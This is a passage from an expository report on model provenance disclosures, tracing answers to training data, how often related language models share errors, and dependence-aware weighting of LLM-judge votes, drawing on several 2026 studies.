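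The rules on datasets are much looser, partly to protect trade secrets. Providers report the amount of text as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used of the same type, such as text or images. A provider that combined 40 public text datasets of equal size wouldn't have to name any of them, because each would make up only 2.5%.

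A teacher model can also go unnamed if its text reaches the developer through a public dataset. Such data goes in the template's section on public datasets, where the developer doesn't have to name the model that generated it.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The number of data points can be a general range, and the developer doesn't have to name the model that generated the synthetic data. A summary that only meets these requirements doesn't give enough detail to calculate how much data two models share.

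### Two published summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) both follow the EU template. The Swiss summary covers Apertus 1.5, a family of models with public weights and training data.

| | EU template | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
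| Base model | Name it | None | None |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | Over 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public text datasets | Name each one | Common Crawl | Six, with links |
| Websites crawled | List the largest 10% | Types of site only | No list |
| Models that generated training data | Name those on the market | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | None named, though synthetic data was used |

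OpenAI and Apertus's developers both used text from Common Crawl, which Apertus's developers took from filtered versions such as FineWeb-2. But Common Crawl consists of many collections made at different times, and OpenAI doesn't state which ones it used or how much text it kept. The overlap between the two datasets could be anywhere from close to zero to trillions of tokens.

The Apertus summary is more useful because it leads to datasets that anyone can download, so a user could measure their overlap with another public dataset directly. Two of the six text datasets come from NVIDIA, so Apertus may share training data with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. A list of model families based on developers or starting weights would treat Apertus and Nemotron as unrelated.

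According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, but OpenAI trained it partly on text from three earlier GPT models. A list that grouped models by developer would already put these four models together. The names of the third-party models that OpenAI also used would be more informative, but the summary omits them.

These two summaries are fairly typical of commercial and open developers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, checked summaries against 242 criteria. In January 2026, they could find only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the four disclosed that the Polish model Bielik v3 is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so the two belong in one family.

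More developers have published summaries since enforcement began, but the detail remains poor. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none had listed the specific websites it crawled. The lab's assessment of Anthropic's summary, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), found that Common Crawl was the only dataset named and that Anthropic did not list the models that generated its synthetic data. Comparing the Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra summaries would therefore show one shared dataset name, which isn't enough to calculate what percentage of their training data overlaps.

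By early December 2026, the lab had found 80 summaries and believed 46 other models should have had one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency* page. It grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ and D+, and Apertus 1.5's got B+ and A+. The grades were not designed to measure whether a reader can calculate overlap, and even the Apertus summary doesn't give token counts for individual datasets.

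### Tracing an answer to training text

A list of datasets can't show which document lies behind a particular answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches a model's entire training data for passages that match its answer word for word. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens:

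1. Starting from each word in the answer, find the longest passage that also appears in the training data. Discard any that lie within a longer match.
2. Keep the passages least likely to occur by chance, up to about 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording fits the question and the whole answer.

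The first step is fast because the researchers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so looking up a passage is like finding a word in a dictionary. The most demanding parts of the search took 4.5 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens, with up to 23 passages each.

The tool estimates how likely a passage is to occur by chance by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. A passage of three tokens that each make up 1% of the training data gets a score of one in a million. One with two tokens that each make up 0.001% gets one in 10 billion, so it ranks higher even though it is shorter. Liu and colleagues found that this method led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest passages.

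In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in the model's training data. A user can open the document and often find the original web page's address. If several open models gave the same answer, a user could check whether it appears in the same document in each model's training data.

But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The model might have learned about the Space Needle from thousands of pages with different wording. A page that began "It is a myth that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" would also match. The documents were only moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document 1.82 on average and the top five 1.50.

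Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with some names changed. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on seven-token passages, which seldom contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name broke the match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

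*TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. In the test it describes, researchers train a model further on a set of short texts and look for questions that it answers correctly only afterwards. They then check whether a tracing method can find the texts that state each newly learned fact. The extra training probably supplied each fact, but proving that a particular text did so would require retraining the model without that text. Doing that for every answer from a large model would take far too much computation.

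### Counting the sources behind an answer

Models that search the web can cite the pages they used, which makes tracing easier. Suppose five models agree on a yes-or-no claim and each cites a different page. Four of the pages repeat one news report, and the fifth is a separate official document. The claim has five votes and five citations but rests on two sources. A user could find this out as follows:

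1. Read each cited page and discard any that doesn't support the claim.
2. Merge pages with the same address or nearly identical text.
3. Follow links and credits, such as "according to Reuters", back to the original report. Merge the pages that lead to the same one.
4. Count the sources that remain.

The third step catches rewritten stories, which text matching can miss. If a page doesn't credit its source, an unusual quotation or a shared mistake may still reveal that source, as with copied website listings.

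The four models that read the same report are not entirely redundant, because one of them might have misread it. Suppose that each original source is right 80% of the time and that each model reads its source correctly 90% of the time. When a model misreads, it gives the opposite answer. If all these errors are independent, agreement has the following effect:

| Models that agree | Odds that the claim is true multiplied by |
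|---|---|
| One model reading one source | 2.8 |
| Four models reading the same source | 4.0 |
| Four models reading one source and a fifth reading another | 11 |
| Five models reading five independent sources | 187 |

The three extra readers raise the factor from 2.8 to almost 4 by nearly ruling out a misreading. More readers could not raise it above 4, because they can't correct an error in the report itself. The fifth model adds more than those three together because it uses a second source. If the official document relied on the same news report, the combined factor would drop from 11 to about 4.

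Merging sources can discard independent evidence. If one of the four pages repeats the news report but adds an interview with a witness, it deserves part of a separate vote. Two reporters at the same event might publish the same facts independently. Merging their reports just because they agree would repeat the mistake of penalizing accurate climate models for resembling one another.

Discounting copies raised accuracy in the bookstore experiment, but the gain might be smaller for language models because they can cite pages they barely used. A model could answer from what it learned in training and then find a page that agrees. Two models that cite different pages may still have learned the claim from the same training document.

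### When the records show no connection

If reliable records show that two models have a common teacher, users have good reason to check for shared errors. A missing record is much weaker evidence that the models have no common teacher. Suppose half the pairs in a collection of models share a teacher, and each developer discloses its teachers 30% of the time, independently of the others. The records show a shared teacher only if both developers disclose it, which happens 9% of the time. For a pair with no recorded connection, the probability of a shared teacher is still 48%, barely below the initial 50%. If each developer disclosed its teachers 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 16%.

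Developers have commercial reasons to leave out details. A detailed list of datasets could help competitors or support a copyright claim, and some companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train rival models. The AI Accountability Lab's August review found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used each particular work.

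Records can also be missing because they aren't due yet. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lab says Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have a summary, but it couldn't find one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the EU rules took effect, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary.

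## Whether shared lineage predicts shared errors

Fingerprints and provenance records can show that two models are related, but discounting their votes makes sense only if related models make the same mistakes much more often than unrelated ones do. Giving each family one vote also requires errors from different families to be close to independent. Researchers can test both conditions by giving many models the same questions and comparing how often related and unrelated pairs make the same errors.

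### Hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers recorded by two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers open models, including many that users have fine-tuned, and most of its questions have ten options. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covers open and closed models, mostly from larger companies, and its questions have four options.

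The researchers took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Error correlation measures whether two models are wrong on the same questions, but not whether their wrong answers match. Both affect the result of a vote. If three of five models are wrong, the two correct models still win when the three each pick a different option, but lose when all three pick the same one.

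| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both err | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of a shared company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | +7.6 points | Not tested |
| Effect of both models being more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

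The last three rows come from regressions, which estimate each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. The accuracy row is the sum of the coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation above average.

On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same family agree more often, but most of their agreement above chance also appears between unrelated models. The regression predicts 40% agreement for two otherwise average models that share neither a company nor an architecture, and 54% for two that share both. Chance would give 13%, so the unrelated pair's agreement above chance is about two-thirds of the related pair's.

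The company effect was smaller on HELM, where many developers don't disclose their architectures. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and coming from the same company had no statistically significant effect on how strongly the models' errors correlated.

The tiny standard errors understate the uncertainty in these estimates, because the Hugging Face regression treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations even though each model appears in 348 of them. "Same architecture" also covers relationships of very different strength, from two light fine-tunes of one model to two models that share only a design.

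### Why accurate models from different firms err alike

On HELM, accuracy had about six times as large an effect on shared errors as a shared company did. The regression holds company fixed, so common ownership can't explain the effect of accuracy. That effect could arise even between models with no relationship at all.

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and 100 of them have a wrong option so plausible that every model picks it. On the other 900, models err independently, and a model that errs picks one of the wrong options at random. Weak models err on 40% of these 900 questions and strong models on 5%.

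Two weak models are both wrong on about 244 questions and give the same wrong answer on 148 of them, or 61%. Two strong models are both wrong on about 102 questions and give the same wrong answer on 99% of them. The percentage is higher because the strong models have stopped making the random mistakes that weak models make, which leaves mostly shared ones, and not because they have copied each other or become more alike.

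A faulty answer key has the same effect, because the test records a shared error when two strong models both give the right answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and better models may be more likely to give them.

The results of *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, fit this explanation. When several models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option. In Arabic, the most common wrong choices were the options designed to look most like the right answer. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, they chose all types of wrong option almost equally often.

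### A pair with no known relationship

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 shared wrong answers far more often than any other pair of models on HELM, giving the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test, or some 3,100 questions, so their wrong answers differed on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

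Two documented relatives, a Llama 3.2 vision model and the Llama 3.1 language model it appears to build on, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Tempting wrong answers affect every pair, so they can't explain why agreement is so high for this pair. A common ancestor could, as could one model offered under two names or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records. The answers alone don't show which of these happened, but grouping models by developer would miss the connection in all three cases.

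### When two models accept the same false claim

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another, because the checker can approve a mistake it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company.

A common precaution is to choose a checker from another model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two," drawn from five datasets. They define false agreement between two models as the share of false claims that both accept.

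If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is their error correlation, then:

False agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second is the covariance of the errors, which equals r times the product of their standard deviations. An event with probability p, scored as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

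| Error rates | r | Overlap if independent | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| 20% and 10% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within families (0.36) and across them (0.26). In this example, switching to another family reduces false agreement by 1.6 percentage points, while halving one model's error rate reduces it by 3.5. A more accurate model might also have more strongly correlated errors, as happened on the leaderboards, but the third pair would still do better than the second unless its correlation rose above 0.51.

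The measured benefit of using models from different families was even smaller than in the example. False agreement averaged 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each. These models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When they were left out, the average error rates were nearly equal and the reduction in correlation was smaller. False agreement then fell by about one point with the first method and not at all with the second.

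The researchers also repeated the comparison using only models of similar size. In the 72 comparisons that remained, neither method showed a statistically significant reduction in correlation. That could be too few to detect a real effect, but part of the apparent benefit of pairing models from different families may come from their difference in size.

Choosing the least correlated pair of models could lead to more shared errors. On one dataset of short factual statements, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because the least correlated models were less accurate.

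These family comparisons used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false claim. Across all pairs, the average error correlation was similar for written answers (0.25) and the first type of probe (0.28), but the paper doesn't compare families using written answers.

A benefit that is small for a pair of models can be larger for an ensemble. By the formula for the effective number of votes, ten equally correlated models count as 2.4 votes at r = 0.36 and 3.0 at r = 0.26. The upper limit, however many models are added, rises from 2.8 votes to 3.8. Lower correlation is therefore useful if it can be achieved without reducing accuracy.

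### Two tests with smaller models

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, found no sign that related models share more errors. They tested nine models of at most 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions about general knowledge, science, everyday situations and arithmetic. Like Kim and colleagues, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, but then subtracted the rate expected from independent errors.

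| | Pairs | Same wrong answer when both err | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage | 10 | 42.0% | 10.3 points |
| Different lineage | 26 | 43.9% | 11.6 points |

Rozza and colleagues define lineage by pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Five Qwen2.5 models form exactly ten pairs, so the study appears to count Qwen3 as a different lineage. The five differ in size and include specialists in mathematics and programming. One of them answered only 29% of the questions correctly. Most questions had four options, so many of its errors may have been little more than guesses.

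The researchers also tried adjusting how they combined the answers, to account for the possibility that models of one lineage would all tend toward the same wrong answer. This lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%, so using lineage in this way did not help.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested fifteen models on 529 Fermi problems, which are questions that call for rough numerical estimates, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. The models had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and gave about 2.5 million answers in total.

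The researchers measured errors in powers of ten. An estimate of 100 million for a true value of 1 million is an error of +2, and an estimate of 10,000 is an error of −2. They averaged each model's errors on each question, then calculated how strongly two models' averages correlated across all questions.

The mean correlation was 0.833 for models of the same family and 0.825 for models of different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairs from the same generation, apparently meaning a release such as Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, had a correlation of 0.871, against 0.824 for other pairs. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the researchers ran many exploratory tests and did not correct this result for multiple testing.

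This is a weak test of family effects because a few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate all the correlations. The true values ran from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. On measures less affected by extreme values, the average correlation between models was 0.64 to 0.67. The paper doesn't break those measures down by family, so a modest family effect could be hidden.

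But Fortuna and Bertalanič agree with Gorbett and colleagues about accuracy. When they formed teams of five different models, a team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average error (correlation 0.98) and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were (−0.10). No mixture of models did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate one.

### Why the findings differ

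Other studies do find that models group by family. In Bugaud's study, vision-language models shared more mistakes within families than across them. Ising models, which estimate how strongly pairs of voters are linked, can also reveal groups of AI models from the same provider. Much of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in the models, the questions and the definition of a family.

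Small models make many errors that have nothing to do with what they learned. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) searched the results of 24 models for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended on a single model with about a billion parameters. Biases like this can make unrelated models look alike or hide errors that related models share.

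Similar size can also be mistaken for shared ancestry. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the more two models differed in size, the less they agreed on their errors, even with company and architecture held fixed. A family of similar-sized models will therefore look more closely related than one that ranges from 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, like the Qwen2.5 models in Rozza and colleagues' test.

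The type of question affects how often wrong answers can match. On an earlier set of 360 questions, a third of them open-ended arithmetic problems, Rozza and colleagues found excess agreement of only 1.2 points within lineages and 3.5 across them. Adding 1,200 four-option questions raised both figures considerably. But a short list of options doesn't always concentrate errors. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, the wrong answers were spread roughly evenly over the three wrong options, even though the designers made one resemble the right answer.

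The two studies may disagree mainly because they define a model family differently. Two fine-tuned versions of one model start from the same weights, whereas two sizes from the same series usually have separately trained weights. The Hugging Face data contain many pairs of fine-tuned versions, while the study by Rozza and colleagues contains mostly pairs of different sizes. If shared weights cause more shared errors than a shared developer does, both studies could be right.

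Finally, the result depends on how researchers account for question difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that agreement is excessive only relative to a baseline, the amount of agreement the analyst expects. With some baselines, the estimated excess can almost disappear. This happens in the earlier example of easy and misleading questions, where the models' errors are correlated across the whole test but independent within each type of question.

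Researchers usually have to infer a question's difficulty from the models' failures, so correcting for difficulty can remove a real family effect. Suppose five of the ten models in a test are related and share a false belief, while the other five answer correctly. Half the models fail, so the question looks moderately hard, and the correction may attribute the family's shared mistake to difficulty.

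As with Kohli's panel, someone deciding how far to trust a unanimous answer doesn't need to adjust for question difficulty, because the cause of shared errors matters little. But deciding which models to discount requires knowing whether related models share more errors than other pairs do on the same questions.

### Explanations that don't require a common ancestor

Spiro suggests that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made such similar forecasting errors because their training data overlaps and their later training and architectures are similar. Shared web text could teach models the same false claims and the same assumptions about how often events happen.

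The later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters at different companies like the same kind of answer, the models may become cautious or confident on the same questions. Comparing models' errors before and after this stage would test this, but Spiro had only the finished models. The third explanation is that nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that may favour some mistakes over others.

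Models may also converge as they become more capable. Kim and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Goel and colleagues that measured similarity differently and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They mention research showing that different models' internal representations can be translated into one another, which might help explain this. But agreement on errors can rise with accuracy even if models don't converge, as the example with 100 tempting questions shows.

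The questions themselves explain some of the overlap, because people fall for the same wrong answers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared models' choices with those of human test-takers on 502 reading questions. The models' answers identified the wrong option people chose most often on 53.9% of the questions, compared with 34.9% expected by chance. This doesn't show whether the wording misled people and models separately or whether models learned the misconceptions from human writing.

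Faulty answer keys seem to account for less of the shared error, at least in the estimation study. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of their 529 questions because the models agreed with one another but were far from the official answer. They could check four of the 29 independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

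### How much to discount

The case for discounting is strongest for copies. In the estimation study, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the usual formula, 30 answers from one model count as 1.1 independent votes, and one answer from each of 30 different models would count as about 1.7. Near-copies can have a similar effect. After Ali removed the effect of guessing, what remained was barely statistically significant, and Ali traced it partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

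A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows the same contrast between copies and less closely related models. Each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When all the firms used one model, they all rejected the same three-quarters of applicants. Giving them different models from the same company reduced the share of applicants that every firm rejected, and choosing models at random from several companies reduced it only a little more. Even with 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so this overlap may not all be error.

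Known copies should therefore share roughly one vote, even before anyone has measured their errors on the task. For models that share only a developer or a series, the evidence supports a smaller discount, and users should check its size on questions with known answers. Models from different families still shouldn't count as fully independent. At a correlation of 0.26, the lowest cross-family average in any of these studies, five models would count as about 2.5 independent votes.

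## Weights estimated from the models' own mistakes

Family labels predict shared mistakes only roughly, and they miss links between models from different companies. A user who has many questions and every model's answers can ignore ancestry and estimate directly which models tend to err on the same questions. The user can then use these estimates to set the voting weights or choose which models to include.

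### Failing together on easy questions

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek). They looked for pairs that share more mistakes than the difficulty of the questions can explain. Their behavioural entanglement index scores each pair as follows:

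1. Rate each question's difficulty by the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong.
2. For each model in the pair, estimate how likely it is to fail at that level of difficulty.
3. Multiply the two probabilities. The result is the chance that both would fail if, among equally difficult questions, they failed independently.
4. Score the question 1 if both models failed and 0 if not, then subtract that chance.
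5. Multiply the result by the question's easiness (1 minus its difficulty), raised to a chosen power, and average over all the questions.

Suppose 2 of the other 16 models fail a question, and each model in the pair fails 10% of questions at this level. If their errors were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. If both do fail, the excess is 0.99, which is multiplied by the question's easiness of 0.875 (14 of 16) to give 0.87. On a question that 14 of the 16 fail, where each model in the pair has a 90% chance of failing, a joint failure adds only 0.02. The weighting also limits how much a pair's score falls when one of them gets a hard question right, since a right answer may show only that the model is capable.

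To test whether a score could be due to chance, the researchers simulated each model's failures many times, drawing them independently from the probabilities in step 2. They counted how often the simulated score was as high as the real one. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, since 18 models form 153 pairs.

### Choosing the same wrong option

A second index, cumulative information gain, measures whether two models that both fail a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option more often than expected. Unrelated models often match because some options are tempting. Kuai and colleagues therefore estimate each wrong option's appeal from the choices of the other models that failed. If the wrong options have probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, two independent models would match with probability:

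c = π₁² + π₂² + …

A match adds (1 − c) × (−ln c) to the pair's total, and a mismatch subtracts c × (−ln c). The index is this total divided by the number of questions. The factor −ln c gives more weight to questions where a match would be surprising.

Suppose six other models fail a question that has three wrong options. If two chose each option, c is 1/3 and a match adds 0.73. If all six chose the same option, c is 0.63 and a match adds only 0.17. The calculation adds one imaginary vote to each option so that none has a probability of zero. The basic method for detecting copied websites also relies on shared false values, but it treats all wrong values as equally likely.

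Both indices take their baseline from the other models, including the rest of the pair's family, so they can hide a family's shared mistake, as other corrections for difficulty can. If all 16 of the other models fail, the easiness is zero and the question has no effect on the first index. This does little harm when setting weights, because moving weight among models that all agree can't change the answer. But it means a low score doesn't show that a panel is reliable.

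The pair Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score on both indices. Of the ten highest scores for joint failure, six were for pairs within the Llama or Qwen family, and the other four were for a Llama model paired with a Qwen model. Pairs from different developers were more common among the highest scores for matching wrong options. They made up five of the nine that the paper lists, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5. Both pairs would count as unrelated on a list of model families.

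The scores also predicted which judges were too lenient towards which models. For each judge and each model it graded, the researchers measured how far the judge's precision, the share of its approvals that were correct, fell below its usual level. The shortfall tended to be larger when the two were more entangled. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the rank correlation was 0.51 for joint failure and 0.52 for matching wrong options. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the figures were 0.44 and 0.46.

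Some of this association could come from the judged models' accuracy instead. A judge that approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 98% for a model that is right 90% of the time, but 82% for a model that is right half the time.

### Turning the scores into weights

Kuai and colleagues rescale the two indices and combine them into one entanglement score for each pair. The weight of a judge is then proportional to:

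q^κ × exp(−η₁R − η₂T)

Here q is the judge's competence, estimated on questions with known answers. R is its average entanglement with the other judges, and T is its entanglement with the model it is grading. The constants κ, η₁ and η₂ set how strongly each factor affects the weight. Like the climate rule, this one multiplies performance by independence, but T also makes a judge's weight depend on the model it is grading.

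Suppose two equally competent judges on a larger panel have redundancies R of 0.1 and 0.6, the same T, and a penalty strength η₁ of 2. Their penalty factors are exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and exp(−1.2), or 0.30. The first judge gets 73% of their combined weight and the second gets 27%. If they were the only two judges, their redundancies would be equal and the penalty would cancel out.

The rule protects poorly against large numbers of copies. Because R is an average, it can't exceed 1 if the highest entanglement score is 1, so no judge's weight can fall below exp(−η₁) times its undiscounted value. Suppose a panel has one independent judge and several exact copies of another, all equally competent, with η₁ = 2. Two copies together get 0.74 times the independent judge's weight, four get 0.89 times, ten get 1.7 times and a hundred get 14 times. The climate rule would give the copies one vote in total,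 however many there were.

Kuai and colleagues tested their rule with only three judges, who decided whether other models' answers were correct. They used 500 labelled questions to set the constants and another 500 to measure the results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.7% |
| Weights for competence only | 88.1% |
| Weights for competence and dependence | 88.2% |

The full rule beat majority voting by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy and 2.6 in precision. But weighting by competence alone gained 3.4 points in accuracy, so the dependence penalties added only about 0.1 points. An earlier version of the paper reported 89.6% accuracy for the full rule and the same figures as the later version for the other two methods, so the penalties appeared to add 1.5 points.

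If the side with more than half the weight wins, weights can change a three-judge panel's yes-or-no verdict only when one judge holds more than half of the total. That judge then decides every case alone. Otherwise, any two judges outvote the third, as in a majority vote. Most of the gain therefore probably came from following one good judge.

### Pairwise couplings

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the whole pattern of votes instead of attaching a penalty to each judge. Physicists developed Ising models to describe magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. In this version, the atoms are judges who vote yes (J = 1) or no (J = 0), and the probability of a pattern of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to:

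exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The number hⱼ is judge j's tendency to vote yes. A positive coupling Wⱼₖ between judges j and k makes it more likely that both vote yes, and a negative one makes it less likely. The tendencies depend on whether the true answer is yes or no, and the couplings may too.

Bayes' rule compares the probability of the observed votes if the answer is yes with their probability if it is no. If the couplings are the same in both cases, they cancel, leaving a weighted vote. The weights still differ from those for independent judges, because the couplings affect the estimated tendencies. If the couplings differ, a term for each pair of votes remains, and no set of fixed weights gives the same result.

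The table shows the difference for a panel of two judges, each right 80% of the time. The middle column of figures assumes an error correlation of 0.5 whatever the true answer is. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 when the true answer is no and zero when it is yes.

| Votes | Odds of yes, independent errors | Odds of yes, equal couplings | Odds of yes, unequal couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
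| Both yes | Multiplied by 16 | Multiplied by 6 | Multiplied by 5.3 |
| One yes, one no | Unchanged | Unchanged | Multiplied by 2 |
| Both no | Divided by 16 | Divided by 6 | Divided by 18 |

With equal couplings, changing either vote from no to yes multiplies the odds by 6, so a weighted vote can reproduce the column. With unequal couplings, changing one vote to yes multiplies the odds by 36, and then changing the other multiplies them by only 2.7. A split vote also becomes evidence for yes, because these judges seldom disagree when the answer is no.

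In the paper's most extreme theoretical case, each judge is no better than chance. The judges tend to vote together, for either yes or no, when the true answer is yes, and they split almost evenly when it is no. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, while a rule based on the size of the majority approaches perfect accuracy as judges are added. The paper also proves a similar result for judges who are each better than chance.

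In a numerical example with three judges, the independence-based method puts the probability of yes at 97%, while the correct calculation puts it at 4%. However, two of the judges are wrong much more often than they are right, so the example shows only that an error this large is possible.

### Fitting the couplings without an answer key

The Ising method estimates the couplings and the true answers together, from votes alone:

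1. Begin with a rough probability that each question's answer is yes, such as the share of judges who voted yes.
2. Estimate the tendencies and couplings for true yes answers, counting each question in proportion to that probability. Do the same for true no answers, using the remaining probability.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for every question.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

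An exact calculation has to cover every possible pattern of votes, so Balasubramanian and colleagues use an approximation that predicts each judge's vote from the other judges' votes.

In tests of the method, the judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether an online comment is toxic, and whether a summary of a news article is correct. The preprint gives results for six judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and the poster for the International Conference on Machine Learning gives results for ten from the same companies. The independence-based method in the table weights the judges but assumes that their errors are independent.

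| Task and number of judges | Independence-based | Equal couplings | Unequal couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, 6 | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Relevance, 10 | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity, 6 | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Toxicity, 10 | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, 6 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Summaries, 10 | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Unequal couplings added 6 to 10 points, much more than the 0.1 points that the dependence penalties added in the latest version of the other study. But the simpler version did slightly better on summaries with ten judges. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so the flexible version has to estimate 90 couplings instead of 45, and the summary task had the fewest examples.

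These results warrant some caution because the researchers adjusted some settings by hand for the best performance, which presumably meant checking the results against known answers. The table's comparisons also omit the best single judge, so they don't show whether a user with a few labelled questions could do as well by following one model. On summaries, about half of which were correct, the independence-based method with six judges was only 11 points better than a coin toss.

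### Choosing models by the information they add

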